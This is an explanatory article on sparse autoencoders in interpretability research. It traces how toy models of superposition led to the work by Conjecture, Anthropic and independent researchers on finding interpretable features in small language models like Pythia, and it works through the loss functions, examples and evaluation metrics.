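# Sparse autoencoder features: the parallel discovery at Anthropic and among independent researchers

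## What is a sparse autoencoder feature?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts that people can interpret. Each part is called a feature. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs.

Two groups reported in the autumn of 2023 that the technique works on language models. In September, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) described features from small models in the public Pythia family. On 4 October, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) described features from a one-layer model that the second group had trained at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude.

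### Activations, neurons and the residual stream

GPT, Claude and Pythia are all transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers (a vector) called the residual stream. Every layer reads from the residual stream and adds a result to it. The model then turns the final state into a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. An activation is the vector that the model computes for one token at one point inside the model. The residual stream holds 512 numbers per token in Pythia-70M, which has about 70 million parameters, and 1,024 in Pythia-410M.

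Within a layer, the attention part moves information between tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer then processes each token separately. The MLP layer consists of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, passes that sum through a simple function, and uses the result to scale a fixed vector of its own, which it adds to the residual stream. Anthropic's one-layer model has 512 neurons and a residual stream of 128 numbers. Its neurons use the function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged.

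Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Researchers therefore can't understand a model by labeling each neuron with a single concept. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in their model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A well-known neuron in the image model Inception v1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers can't tell from a high value on such a neuron which of its concepts is present. Individual coordinates of the residual stream are also poor units to study, since Cunningham and colleagues found them no more interpretable than random directions.

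### Superposition

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold far more that are nearly at right angles, and their possible number grows exponentially with the dimension (Bal 2026, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*). Overlap causes interference, as a feature that is present also registers faintly along its neighbours' directions. This interference stays low as long as few features are present at once. Most concepts are rare enough for this to hold. For example, few passages contain Korean, and few of those also contain an HTTP request. Anthropic researchers had shown superposition in a toy model in 2022.

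Under superposition a concept corresponds to a direction that runs across many neurons, and any one neuron takes part in many concepts.

A neuron can become polysemantic even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues describe a model with a single neuron that is either on or off, and text in which exactly one of four equally common features, A to D, is always present. Each feature determines a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its prediction evenly among three tokens, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron with two meanings. Because of this counterexample and failed experiments, the Anthropic team stopped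 trying to build models whose neurons each have one meaning. The alternative is to train a model as usual and then search its activations for directions.

### The autoencoder and its loss

The search starts from an assumption about the form of an activation x:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each d is a direction of length one, each f is a number that is zero or positive, and b is a constant offset. There are more directions than dimensions, so the equation has many solutions even when the directions are known. The sparsity requirement narrows them down, since nearly all the f's should be zero for any one activation. Mathematicians call the search for such directions dictionary learning. Computing the sparsest solution exactly is NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient way to do it in general. A sparse autoencoder quickly computes an approximate solution instead.

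It has two halves. The encoder takes the activation and computes the strengths of the features:

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

The decoder adds up the directions in those proportions to rebuild the activation:

x̂ = Df + b

Training sets the matrices E and D and the bias vectors b and c. The columns of D are the directions d₁ to dₘ. The ReLU turns every negative value into an exact zero, which is why most features are off. In the autoencoder that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, the encoder maps 512 neuron activations to 4,096 features. They let E and D differ, whereas Cunningham and colleagues mostly used a single matrix for both encoding and decoding, and no bias b.

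A feature is one learned unit of the autoencoder, together with its direction. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) use the word only for these learned units and note that they need not be interpretable. Whatever the language model itself represents is usually called a "ground-truth feature", and it is disputed whether the learned features match the ground-truth ones.

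Training minimises a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction penalises reconstruction error. The L1 norm of f, the sum of the feature strengths, penalises activity, and the weight λ sets the balance between them. Counting the active features would be a more direct penalty, but the count changes in whole steps, so it has no useful gradient for training. The directions must also keep a fixed length. Otherwise training could halve every strength and double the length of every direction, which would halve the L1 penalty without making anything sparser.

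Researchers run the language model over a large body of text, save its activations at one chosen place in the model, and train the autoencoder on them without labels. Some learned units never activate on any text, and researchers call these dead features. They usually report two numbers to evaluate the whole autoencoder. L0 is the average number of features active on a token. "Loss recovered" measures how well the language model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. A score of 100% means it predicts as well as it does with the real activation, and 0% means the reconstruction does no better than a vector of zeros.

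### A worked example

Take a model with a two-dimensional activation space and three features, whose directions lie 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose the model produces the activation (2, 0), which equals 2d₁. Because the three directions sum to zero, it also equals 3d₁ + d₂ + d₃. Both combinations reconstruct the activation perfectly, so their losses differ only in the L1 penalty. The coefficients sum to 2 in the sparse combination and 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 in the other. With λ = 0.1, the losses are 0.2 and 0.5, so training moves towards the sparse combination.

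The encoder can reach this answer in one step if each row of E equals the matching direction and the biases are zero. Multiplying (2, 0) by the three rows gives 2, −1 and −1, and the ReLU turns these into 2, 0 and 0. The same encoder is less accurate when two features are present together. If d₁ and d₂ both have strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and the encoder returns 0.5 for each, half the true value. Because of this interference, superposition works only for features that rarely occur together.

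The L1 penalty also makes feature strengths slightly too small. For the activation (2, 0), with only d₁ active at strength a, the loss is (2 − a)² + 0.1a. Its slope is zero where 2(2 − a) = 0.1, at a = 1.95. There the squared error is 0.0025 and the penalty is 0.195, for a total of 0.1975, slightly below the 0.2 of the perfect reconstruction. Researchers call this effect shrinkage, and statisticians have long known it from the Lasso, a regression method with the same penalty. *Fixing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, a post from the MATS research training programme, derives the general rule that the penalty lowers a feature's strength by λ/2 whatever its true value, or to zero if the feature is weaker than λ/2. If the loss averages the squared error over the entries of the activation instead of summing it, as in some papers, the reduction is multiplied by the number of entries, so values of λ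 from different papers are not directly comparable.

In practice the effect is larger than the gap between 1.95 and 2 suggests. *Fixing Feature Suppression in SAEs* reports that in an experiment on Pythia-70M, reconstructions averaged less than 90% of the original activation's length in every layer but the last. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) proposes one remedy, TopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest feature strengths for each activation. Bal compared the designs on a toy model by re-fitting the strengths of the active features after training. The best strengths were 22.5% higher than the learned ones for the L1 version, but almost the same for TopK.

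But dropping the penalty brings back the ambiguity in the example. If k is 3 or more, 2d₁ and 3d₁ + d₂ + d₃ are equally good under TopK. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) identifies this problem along the direction in which a model's activations vary most, where several partly aligned features can together represent what one could. Adding an L1 penalty to TopK made the features more similar across training runs with different random starting points.

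### How researchers check a feature

A low loss shows that the autoencoder can reconstruct each activation accurately from only a few directions. The loss doesn't measure whether a given feature stands for something, so researchers have to find that out separately.

To interpret a feature, researchers begin with the text that activates it. One feature in the dictionary of Cunningham and colleagues fires mostly on apostrophes, and its weaker activations fall on similar tokens such as other punctuation. Weak activations are worth checking because many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning when a researcher reads only the passages that activate them most strongly. Researchers can also check whether a feature fires whenever its concept occurs. The apostrophe feature does not fire on every apostrophe, and other features cover those in words like "they'll" and "don't".

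Ablation tests what the feature does by subtracting its contribution from the activation, letting the model finish its computation, and comparing the predictions with and without it. When Cunningham and colleagues removed the apostrophe feature, the logit for "s" fell most. That token follows an apostrophe in possessives and in "let's". Ablation gives stronger evidence than the text that activates the feature, because the autoencoder was trained only on activations, not on their effect on the output.

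In steering, the researcher sets a feature's activation by hand and observes how the output changes. Bricken and colleagues prompted their model with the numbers from 1 to 10 and held a feature for Arabic script at the highest value they had observed. The model then produced Arabic script.

These methods take a person's time for each feature, and a dictionary holds thousands. For larger numbers, both 2023 papers turned to a procedure that Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had published at OpenAI in May of that year for neurons. One language model writes an explanation of when the neuron fires. A language model then uses the explanation to guess the neuron's activations on other text, and the score measures how well the guesses match the truth. Cunningham and colleagues applied it to features as follows:

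1. They recorded the feature's activation on every token of 50,000 text fragments, each 64 tokens long, and rescaled the values to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. They took the 20 fragments with the highest activations, showed five of them to GPT-4 with the values attached, and asked for an explanation.
3. They gave the explanation to GPT-3.5, together with five other highly activating fragments and five random ones, and had it estimate the activation on each token.
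4. They computed the correlation between the estimates and the real activations. This is the autointerpretability score.

A score of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and 0 would mean no relation. The feature that GPT-4 described as firing on the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55. Another, described as "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11, so the description was useless. Anthropic's version used Claude for both jobs, sampled text from across the feature's whole range of activation strengths, and correlated ranks instead of raw values. The two papers' scores are therefore on different scales, and only comparisons within one paper mean much.

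Few explanations of single neurons scored highly. OpenAI's summary of the original work, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports just over 1,000 explanations that scored 0.8 or more among GPT-2's 307,200 neurons. It also acknowledges that the method describes how a neuron's activity correlates with the input text but doesn't explain what the neuron does downstream. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tests whether a neuron fires on all and only the inputs that an explanation picks out, and whether changing the neuron changes the model's behaviour accordingly. Even GPT-4's most confident explanations did badly on both tests.

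The score can mislead for features too. Bricken and colleagues trained an autoencoder on a copy of their model with randomly shuffled weights, and its features had a higher median score than those from the real model. Many of the shuffled model's features each fired on one particular token, which made them easy to describe and predict. The score is best read as a measure of how well a short description fits, and should be used alongside ablation or steering.

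A unit's direction can match a feature even if the unit doesn't fire for it. Bal built a toy model with known ground-truth features and looked for learned units whose directions matched them. In a well-trained autoencoder, 22 ground-truth features had a close match, but for two of them the matching unit never fired when the feature was present. Ablating such a unit does nothing. Some such units still steered the model precisely, because steering uses the decoder's direction, while firing depends on the encoder.

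### What access the method requires

Outsiders' access to a company's models can vary widely. With an API, a user sends text to the developer's servers and receives text back, sometimes with token probabilities. This is barely enough access to have a model explain features. Cunningham and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for the guessing step because OpenAI's public API returned the necessary probabilities for GPT-3.5 but not for GPT-4. Ordinary text APIs do not return activations, so users cannot find features in the underlying model through them.

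Training a sparse autoencoder requires running the model and recording millions of its activations. Ablation and steering require changing activations during the computation. A researcher with a suitable computer can do all of this with an open-weights model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download. The Pythia models are an example. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released them in 2023 as a suite in many sizes for studying how language models develop with training and scale.

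Internal access lets researchers do the same with models that a developer has not published. Anthropic's interpretability team has this access to Claude, a production model whose users see only its output. The two kinds of access differ in which models a researcher can study, but either works equally well for training an autoencoder, which needs only the model's activations from the developer.

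## How did toy models of superposition lead to sparse autoencoders?

Dictionary learning is decades older than the language models it is now used to analyze. In 1997 Bruno Olshausen and David Field, two vision researchers, applied it to small patches of photographs of natural scenes. They looked for a set of patterns that could approximate every patch as a weighted sum of a few of them, with more patterns in the set than pixels in a patch. The resulting patterns looked like short edges at particular positions and angles, similar to those that cells in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, respond to.

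Language researchers later did this with word embeddings, in which every word has one fixed vector. Faruqui and colleagues turned these vectors into longer ones that were mostly zeros and easier to interpret. Arora and colleagues proposed that the vector for a word with several senses, like "bank", is a sum of vectors for those senses. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call this work the earliest reference to superposition in artificial neural networks that they know of.

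In 2021, Yun and colleagues applied the method to transformers in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*. They hypothesized that a transformer's vector for a word in context is a sparse sum of "transformer factors". They collected these vectors from the residual stream at the outputs of different layers and learned a single dictionary for all of them. To interpret a factor, they looked at the text that activated it most.

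Their work already contained much of what was done in 2023. The main difference is how they computed the strengths of the factors. They used non-negative sparse coding, which alternates between searching for the best strengths given the current dictionary and improving the dictionary given those strengths. The encoder of a sparse autoencoder instead computes the strengths in a single step, which takes much less computation when there are billions of activations.

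### A network with known features

These studies assumed that vectors are sparse sums and found that the parts made sense. That doesn't prove that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, and nobody can check this in a trained language model, because nobody has a list of its features. In work published in September 2022, Elhage and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, avoided this problem by training tiny networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen.

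Each example in their data is a list of n numbers, f₁ to fₙ, which are the strengths of n features. Each number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise falls anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal chance. The network squeezes the list into a shorter vector x with m entries and then tries to restore it:

x = Wf

f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction that the network gives to feature i. Wᵀ is the same matrix with rows and columns swapped, so multiplying by it measures how far x points along each direction. Training minimises a weighted squared error, added up over all features and examples:

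loss = Σ Iᵢ(fᵢ − f′ᵢ)²

The weight Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, which reflects that some features help a real network's predictions more than others.

Without the ReLU, the network learns the m most important features, gives each a direction at right angles to the others, and ignores the rest. With the ReLU, which features it stores, and how, depends on sparsity. Elhage and colleagues show this with five features in two dimensions. When every feature is always present, the network gives the two most important features a dimension each and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stores four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five, and their directions form a pentagon.

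The smallest case, two equally important features in one dimension, shows why sparsity matters. The network can keep one feature and drop the other, or store both in opposite directions, so that x = f₁ − f₂. If it stores both and only f₁ is present, at 0.8, then x is 0.8 and the outputs are ReLU(0.8) = 0.8 and ReLU(−0.8) = 0, which are both correct. Without the ReLU, the second output would be −0.8. The arrangement fails only when both features are present, which is rare when features are sparse. If f₁ is 0.8 and f₂ is 0.5, x is 0.3, and the outputs are 0.3 and 0, each too low by 0.5.

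Let p be the probability that a feature is present. If the network drops one feature and always guesses its average value, the expected squared error is p/3 − p²/4. If it stores both features in opposite directions, both outputs fall short by the smaller of the two strengths whenever both features are present, and the expected squared error is p²/3. Superposition therefore has the lower expected error whenever p is below 4/7. At p = 0.1, its error is about a ninth of that from dropping a feature (0.0033 against 0.0308).

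The two loss curves cross, so the best arrangement changes abruptly at some level of sparsity. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change and found it in trained networks as well as in theory. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the one-dimensional case exactly for a network without biases and found another arrangement, in which the network can give both features the same direction, which conflates them, when both are common and important.

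The pentagon works for similar reasons. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, and the others are 144 degrees apart. If one feature is present at strength 1, the two distant features register at −0.81, which the ReLU sets to zero, and the two neighbours register at +0.31, which it lets through. The model learns a slightly negative bias to reduce this false signal, and slightly longer directions to offset the bias's effect on the true one. The arrangement is fragile. When the experimenters made one of the five features about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best solution became two opposite pairs, with the rare feature left out.

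Larger toy networks produced triangles and tetrahedra too. Elhage and colleagues suspected that this geometry resulted partly from their set-up. Their experiments with correlated features probably matter more for real models. If two features always occur together, the network gives them directions at right angles if possible and similar directions otherwise. If it lacks room even for that, it stores only their sum.

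None of these networks has a ReLU in its middle layer, so they resemble the residual stream more than an MLP layer. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained networks with 40 ReLU neurons in the middle layer to compute the absolute values of 100 inputs. When inputs were common, each neuron responded to one input. As inputs became rarer, a few neurons became polysemantic, meaning they responded to several inputs, and eventually all of them did. Some polysemantic neurons responded strongly to one input and weakly to others, as many neurons in language models do.

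The resemblance is suggestive, but it was the only kind of evidence about real models that the work could provide. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition itself to carry over to real models, but were much less sure that the geometry would. The findings were solid within toy networks. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI, working from an early draft, reproduced the basic results with their own code and without needing a language model.

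### Three ways out of superposition

Elhage and colleagues wanted to list all of a model's features. Such a list would help show that a model will never do something, such as deliberately deceive people. Watching its behaviour can show only that it hasn't done so yet. Superposition makes this difficult, because listing a model's neurons then doesn't list its features. The researchers proposed three ways to deal with superposition.

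One approach, which Anthropic later gave up, was to build models without superposition. This is easy in the toy networks, where an L1 penalty on the middle layer removes superposition but raises the loss. Removing it from a large language model could severely hurt performance, because superposition lets a model act as if it had many more neurons, and language contains a huge number of rare features. Elhage and colleagues use themselves as an example, since language models contain information about them even though they presumably come up in fewer than one in a million tokens. They thought that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some blocks of neurons for each token, might lose less performance.

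Another approach was to train a model as usual and find the feature directions afterwards, which is the old sparse coding problem. This doesn't hurt the model's performance, because it leaves the model unchanged. But the number of features is unknown, and training has already fixed the amount of interference. The scale was also daunting, since the search in a large model might involve millions of neurons and billions of tokens, and there might be a thousand times as many features as neurons.

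The last approach combined the other two by training a model with somewhat less superposition and then searching for its feature directions. Elhage and colleagues argued that a small reduction in superposition should barely increase the loss, because training settles on the amount that minimises the loss, and the loss is nearly flat near a minimum.

*Toy Models of Superposition* didn't choose among the three approaches. But it described controlling whether superposition occurs as the most important open question in practice, which suggests that searching for features after training was not yet the preferred approach.

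Swapping the toy network's two halves gives researchers a way to search for feature directions in a language model. The first half turns feature strengths into an activation, and the second turns the activation back into strengths using a matrix, a bias and a ReLU. Researchers studying a language model have only the activations, so the swapped network starts from an activation, estimates the strengths, and rebuilds the activation from them. It can then learn the directions from activations alone. With a penalty to keep most strengths at zero, this network is a sparse autoencoder.

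### The Conjecture report

Three months after *Toy Models of Superposition*, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tested this idea at Conjecture, an AI safety company in London. They posted Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* in December 2022. Like Elhage and colleagues, they began with artificial data, so they could compare the autoencoder's features with the ground truth.

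They built the data as follows:

1. They drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space. These were the ground-truth features, twice as many as there were dimensions.
2. They gave each feature its own probability of being present. The probabilities fell off exponentially from the first feature to the last, with some random variation, and they scaled them so that five features were present on average.
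3. For each data point, they decided at random which features were present and gave each of those a strength between 0 and 1.
4. They added up the directions in those proportions.

The autoencoder, which was the basic design with an L1 penalty but without the offset b, received only the sums as input. When the penalty was too weak, it reconstructed the data well but still got the features wrong, so good reconstruction alone would have been weak evidence that it had found the right features. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a set of tests that also uses artificial data with known features, reports that a newer design, the Matching Pursuit autoencoder, improves its reconstruction by exploiting the noise from superposition, without learning the ground-truth features.

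Sharkey, Braun and Millidge needed a direct measure of recovery, and they used the mean max cosine similarity (MMCS). The cosine similarity of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Call the ground-truth directions t₁ to t_G and the learned directions d₁ to d_J. Then

MMCS = (1/G) Σ_g max_j cos(t_g, d_j)

This metric takes the maximum similarity between each ground-truth feature and any learned direction, then averages these maximums across the ground-truth features. The maximum is necessary because an autoencoder learns its features in no particular order.

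Suppose the ground-truth directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and an autoencoder has learned (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (0, −1). The first two ground-truth features have perfect matches. The third has a cosine similarity of 0.87 to its closest match, so the MMCS is (1 + 1 + 0.87)/3, or about 0.96.

The measure doesn't penalize duplicates or learned features that match nothing, so an autoencoder with thousands of spurious features can still score 1. A middling average could mean that the autoencoder found every feature approximately, or found half of them exactly and missed the rest. Even random directions score above zero, with an expected score of about 0.2 for 512 directions in 256 dimensions.

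The method worked on the artificial data, which mildly surprised the researchers. With 512 learned features, the autoencoder recovered the ground-truth features for penalty weights from about 0.03 to 0.3. It also recovered nearly all of them when it had up to eight times as many learned features as ground-truth ones. This was encouraging because nobody knows the right number of features for a real model, and the result meant that researchers could choose a large one. Adding noise to the input in place of the penalty worked almost as well, but the amount of noise needed more careful tuning.

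Larger dictionaries needed larger penalty weights, and part of the reason was the way the team had written the loss:

loss = (1/256)‖x − x̂‖² + (α/J)(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_J)

Multiplying by 256 gives the usual form, with λ = 256α/J. λ is half of α with 512 learned features and a sixteenth of α with 4,096, so the same α penalises activity eight times less in the larger dictionary. Sharkey later called the division by J "pretty silly" because it had made good settings harder to find.

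The artificial data were also likely easier to work with than real activations. They had only twice as many features as dimensions, which is a mild degree of superposition. The team wanted correlated features, but their procedure correlated only the probabilities and then drew each feature independently, so the presence of one feature in a data point carried no information about any other. In text, many concepts do occur together, and autoencoders can struggle with that. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* describes later experiments in which autoencoders learned combinations of the true features instead of the features themselves, whatever the learning rate or penalty. They mostly still did this when three quarters of the training examples contained only one true feature.

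### A real language model

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge then ran the autoencoder on the MLP activations of a six-layer language model with 31 million parameters. They had trained the model on Wikipedia text, and each of its MLP layers had 1,024 neurons. They had no ground-truth features to compare with, so they looked for signs that had accompanied feature recovery in the artificial data.

They counted dead features, because in the artificial data these had appeared only when the dictionary was too large or the penalty too strong. They plotted the loss against the penalty weight, because the artificial data had shown a flat stretch where recovery was good. They also compared dictionaries of different sizes, using the MMCS with the smaller dictionary in place of the ground truth. They reasoned that two correct dictionaries should agree, because a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right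 in only one. High agreement is weaker evidence than this suggests, because even in the artificial data some dictionaries that were too small seem to have agreed closely, perhaps because they had all learned the same common features.

The real model matched the artificial data poorly on all three counts. No dead features appeared, even with 102,400 learned features. The loss had no clear peak at any dictionary size. The similarity between dictionaries never rose much above 0.4. Random directions in a space of that size would score below 0.15, so the dictionaries had something in common, but each autoencoder mostly learned features that another did not.

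Conjecture listed possible reasons:

- The dictionaries were still too small, or the autoencoders had not trained for long enough.
- The model's features might not have fixed directions at all, or the activations might contain noise that no dictionary can explain.
- The artificial features could have negative entries, while MLP activations are mostly positive.
- The artificial data contained too little superposition, or had the wrong mix of common and rare features.

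The team took the absence of dead features as very weak evidence that the model had more than 100,000 features. The model's residual stream has 256 dimensions, so 100,000 features would be about 400 per dimension. If that ratio held for larger models, finding their features might take more compute than training them. The team therefore found building models without superposition more attractive. Sharkey later regretted publishing the figure, because many readers took it more seriously than he intended.

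The number of live units was a poor basis for an estimate. If the autoencoders were undertrained, units that would eventually have died could still have been active, and counting live units doesn't show how many of them match something in the model. The report also contained no labelled features from the language model. It established that the simplest kind of autoencoder could recover sparse features from data that actually consisted of them.

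### The April 2023 update

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge returned to the problem in January and February 2023 and posted a short set of slides, *Minor sparse coding update*, that April. They used a much smaller model, which again had six layers but only 16 dimensions in its residual stream and 64 neurons in each MLP layer. They trained autoencoders on the third MLP layer. They also made the artificial data harder, with eight times as many features as dimensions, and let the feature probabilities fall off by a power law instead of exponentially.

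This time the plots for the language model looked much more like those for the artificial data. The team estimated, very tentatively, that the layer had between 512 and 1,024 features, or 8 to 16 per neuron. They suspected that undertraining had spoiled the earlier results. That may be right, but they had also changed the model and the artificial data, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from better training.

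They also read the text that activated the learned features most strongly. One feature fired on the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr", another on Greek letters, another on the 9 in dates such as 19xx, and another on mentions of patients in medical text. From a labelled subset, they estimated that about 600 features had a single, easily named meaning.

A random sample of 31 features that Sharkey and colleagues included with their labels is more mixed. They marked six as polysemantic or possibly so, and a seventh as possibly broken or dead. Several others combine things with no obvious connection. One fires on the token "rational" and on words about terrorists, and another on "parking" and "Im". Still, most of the labels are specific, even though the model's layer had only 64 neurons.

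The team labeled the features by describing the text that strongly activated them. Such descriptions can mislead, and the slides give no labels for neurons or random directions for comparison. The model was also much smaller than those people use in practice. Many of its features concern single tokens or punctuation, so they provide little evidence about whether the method would find more abstract ones.

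### What remained to be shown in mid-2023

By the spring of 2023, the theory of superposition, the autoencoder's design, its loss and training settings, and a measure of feature recovery were all public. Conjecture's code was proprietary, but its description was detailed enough that others, including Trenton Bricken at Anthropic, repeated the experiments on artificial data. In May, OpenAI published an automatic method for scoring explanations of neurons.

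The slides by Sharkey and colleagues end with a list of next steps, most of which the two papers of that autumn would take on. Researchers needed to show that the method worked on larger language models and that its features were more interpretable than neurons or random directions, preferably by a measure that didn't depend on their own judgment. They also needed to change features inside a model to see whether the output changed as expected, and then connect features into circuits, the chains of steps by which a model computes something.

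It was also unclear whether the method would need too much computation and storage to ever be practical for the largest models. The slides propose measuring how the number of features grows with a model's width to find out. For the 31-million-parameter model, the team had stored about 15 million activation vectors, roughly 8 gigabytes for a single layer, and had trained autoencoders many times larger than the layers they were meant to explain.

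## What did the independent researchers find in Pythia models?

Logan Riggs Smith and Hoagy Cunningham began by reproducing Conjecture's results on artificial data. They announced this on 2 June 2023 and published their code so that others could extend it. Two weeks later, Cunningham reported in *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* that they had also repeated Conjecture's language-model experiments.

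On the same day, Robert Huben, who soon joined them, posted *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"*. He presents the search for features as a game. One player secretly picks three directions in three-dimensional space and gives the other player many points, each a combination of two of the directions. The other player has to name the directions. This is possible because the points lie in three planes, and each direction lies along the line where two of the planes meet.

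### A second small transformer

Cunningham and Riggs Smith trained their own model, with six layers, a residual stream of 32 numbers and 128 neurons in each MLP layer. It was twice as wide as the model in Conjecture's April update, but still a poor language model. Its loss of 5.13 corresponds to a perplexity of about 170, so on average it was as uncertain as if choosing among 170 equally likely tokens.

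Conjecture had compared dictionaries by a single average, the MMCS, and in the new experiments this average fell as the dictionaries grew. Cunningham plotted each feature's similarity separately and found two groups. Features in one group had an almost exact match in a larger dictionary, while the best matches for the rest had similarities of 0.25 to 0.4, about what random directions would give. Most features in a dictionary of 512 had a close match. A dictionary of 2,048 had more close matches in total, but most of its features had none, and many of those never activated. These unmatched features lowered the average even as the number of close matches grew.

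Conjecture had divided the penalty by the number of features. The team also dropped this step, and one penalty weight then worked well for a wide range of dictionary sizes.

Longer training gave mixed results. The dictionaries grew more alike, but so slowly that Cunningham couldn't tell whether they would ever fully agree.

He had also expected each feature to involve only some of the neurons, but this was wrong for the small model. He calculated the effective number of neurons that a direction involves, which is 1 for a direction along a single neuron and 128 for one spread evenly over all of them. The features that recurred across dictionaries averaged 85, compared with 82 for random directions.

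### Features in Pythia-70M

Pythia-70M has six layers, numbered 0 to 5. On 5 July, Riggs Smith described features from the 2,048-neuron MLP in layer 2 in *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders*. "Monosemantic" means having one meaning. Like Conjecture, he took a close match between two dictionaries as a sign that a feature was real. He checked only the 70 best-matched features by hand, spending about two minutes on each, so the count of 600 seems to be based mostly on agreement between the dictionaries.

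He studied one feature in detail. It fired on dollar signs in LaTeX, a typesetting language in which a dollar sign opens and closes a formula. He tested this reading in several ways:

- He deleted words from the context one at a time. Words such as "where" and "let", which often introduce a formula, turned out to raise the activation.
- He sampled text from the whole range of activations. Most of it was LaTeX, but a dollar sign in "$ 100 billion tariff" also activated the feature weakly, at 0.14 against 5 for a strong example.
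- He wrote his own examples. Adding the word "sold" made the activation drop sharply.
- He put every token in the vocabulary, one at a time, in front of "for all $". The tokens that lowered the activation most had to do with money.

In one test that counted against his interpretation, he fed the model single tokens on their own, and most of those that strongly activated the feature had no clear link to LaTeX. He thought such inputs might be too unlike normal text to count.

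Riggs Smith also checked that the autoencoder hadn't just copied a neuron that already had one meaning. The feature involved between 3 and 80 neurons, and perhaps several hundred, depending on the cutoff he used. Another of his dictionaries had learned to copy neurons, and nearly every feature in it correlated with just one neuron.

Poorly matched features looked more polysemantic, but most of them were dead, so he couldn't examine them. In a later update he added that dictionaries trained on more data contained meaningful features that a second dictionary had missed. Agreement between two dictionaries was therefore too strict a test of whether a feature was meaningful.

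He had less success working out how the MLP features affected the output. The logit lens, a common shortcut, applies the model's final matrix directly to a feature's direction to see which tokens the feature favours. It gave nothing meaningful for the dollar-sign feature or the ten best-matched features.

It worked much better in the residual stream. A few days later, in *Really Strong Features Found in Residual Stream*, Riggs Smith reported more than 3,000 features from layer 2, and removing them changed the model's predictions in ways that made sense. Most of them stood for a single word or a common pair of word pieces. Others were broader:

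- One fired on German text.
- One fired on text from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. In the training data such text starts with "Q:", and deleting the "Q" greatly reduced the activation.
- One fired on titles with capitalised words. Removing it lowered the log-probability of "Of" by 4, which makes that token about 55 times less likely.
- One fired on last names, and deleting the first name roughly halved its activation.

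The deletions matter because a feature could just record the current token. A feature that weakens when an earlier word is deleted must depend on context, though that dependence can still be simple. One feature fired after "and" and favoured words such as "alike" and "respectively". A commenter suggested that it meant only that the previous token was "and". Riggs Smith mostly agreed, though deleting the word before "and" sometimes affected it too.

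He wrote the post in a hurry and said he had not yet compared the features with any baseline, so nobody could tell how many random directions would have looked just as good.

### The first scores

Cunningham published the comparison on 17 July in *Autointerpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives*. He scored 40 to 150 features from each method using OpenAI's procedure. In an MLP layer of Pythia-70M, the autoencoder's features scored higher than single neurons and random directions.

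A low score didn't always mean that the feature was bad. GPT-4 described one feature as firing on the dollar sign, and the description scored 0.38. The feature also fired on the pound and euro signs, so a broader description would probably have scored higher.

Cunningham worried that comparing autoencoder features with neurons and random directions was unfair. Each feature has a bias, almost always negative, that keeps it at zero unless the activation points strongly enough in its direction. This removes noise that would lower a plain direction's score. He therefore scored the learned directions without their biases, and they still scored higher than neurons and random directions. Adding a similar bias to random directions barely raised their scores.

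In the residual stream, the features scored no higher than the individual coordinates. Cunningham traced this to the scoring procedure, which mixes text fragments that strongly activate a feature with random fragments. Suppose a coordinate takes the values 7, 9, 7, 9 on the four tokens of a numerical passage and 1, 3, 1, 3 on an ordinary one. The explanation "numerical text" leads to a guess of 8 for every token of the first passage and 2 for every token of the second. These guesses have a correlation of 0.95 with the true values, even though the explanation accounts for none of the variation within either passage.

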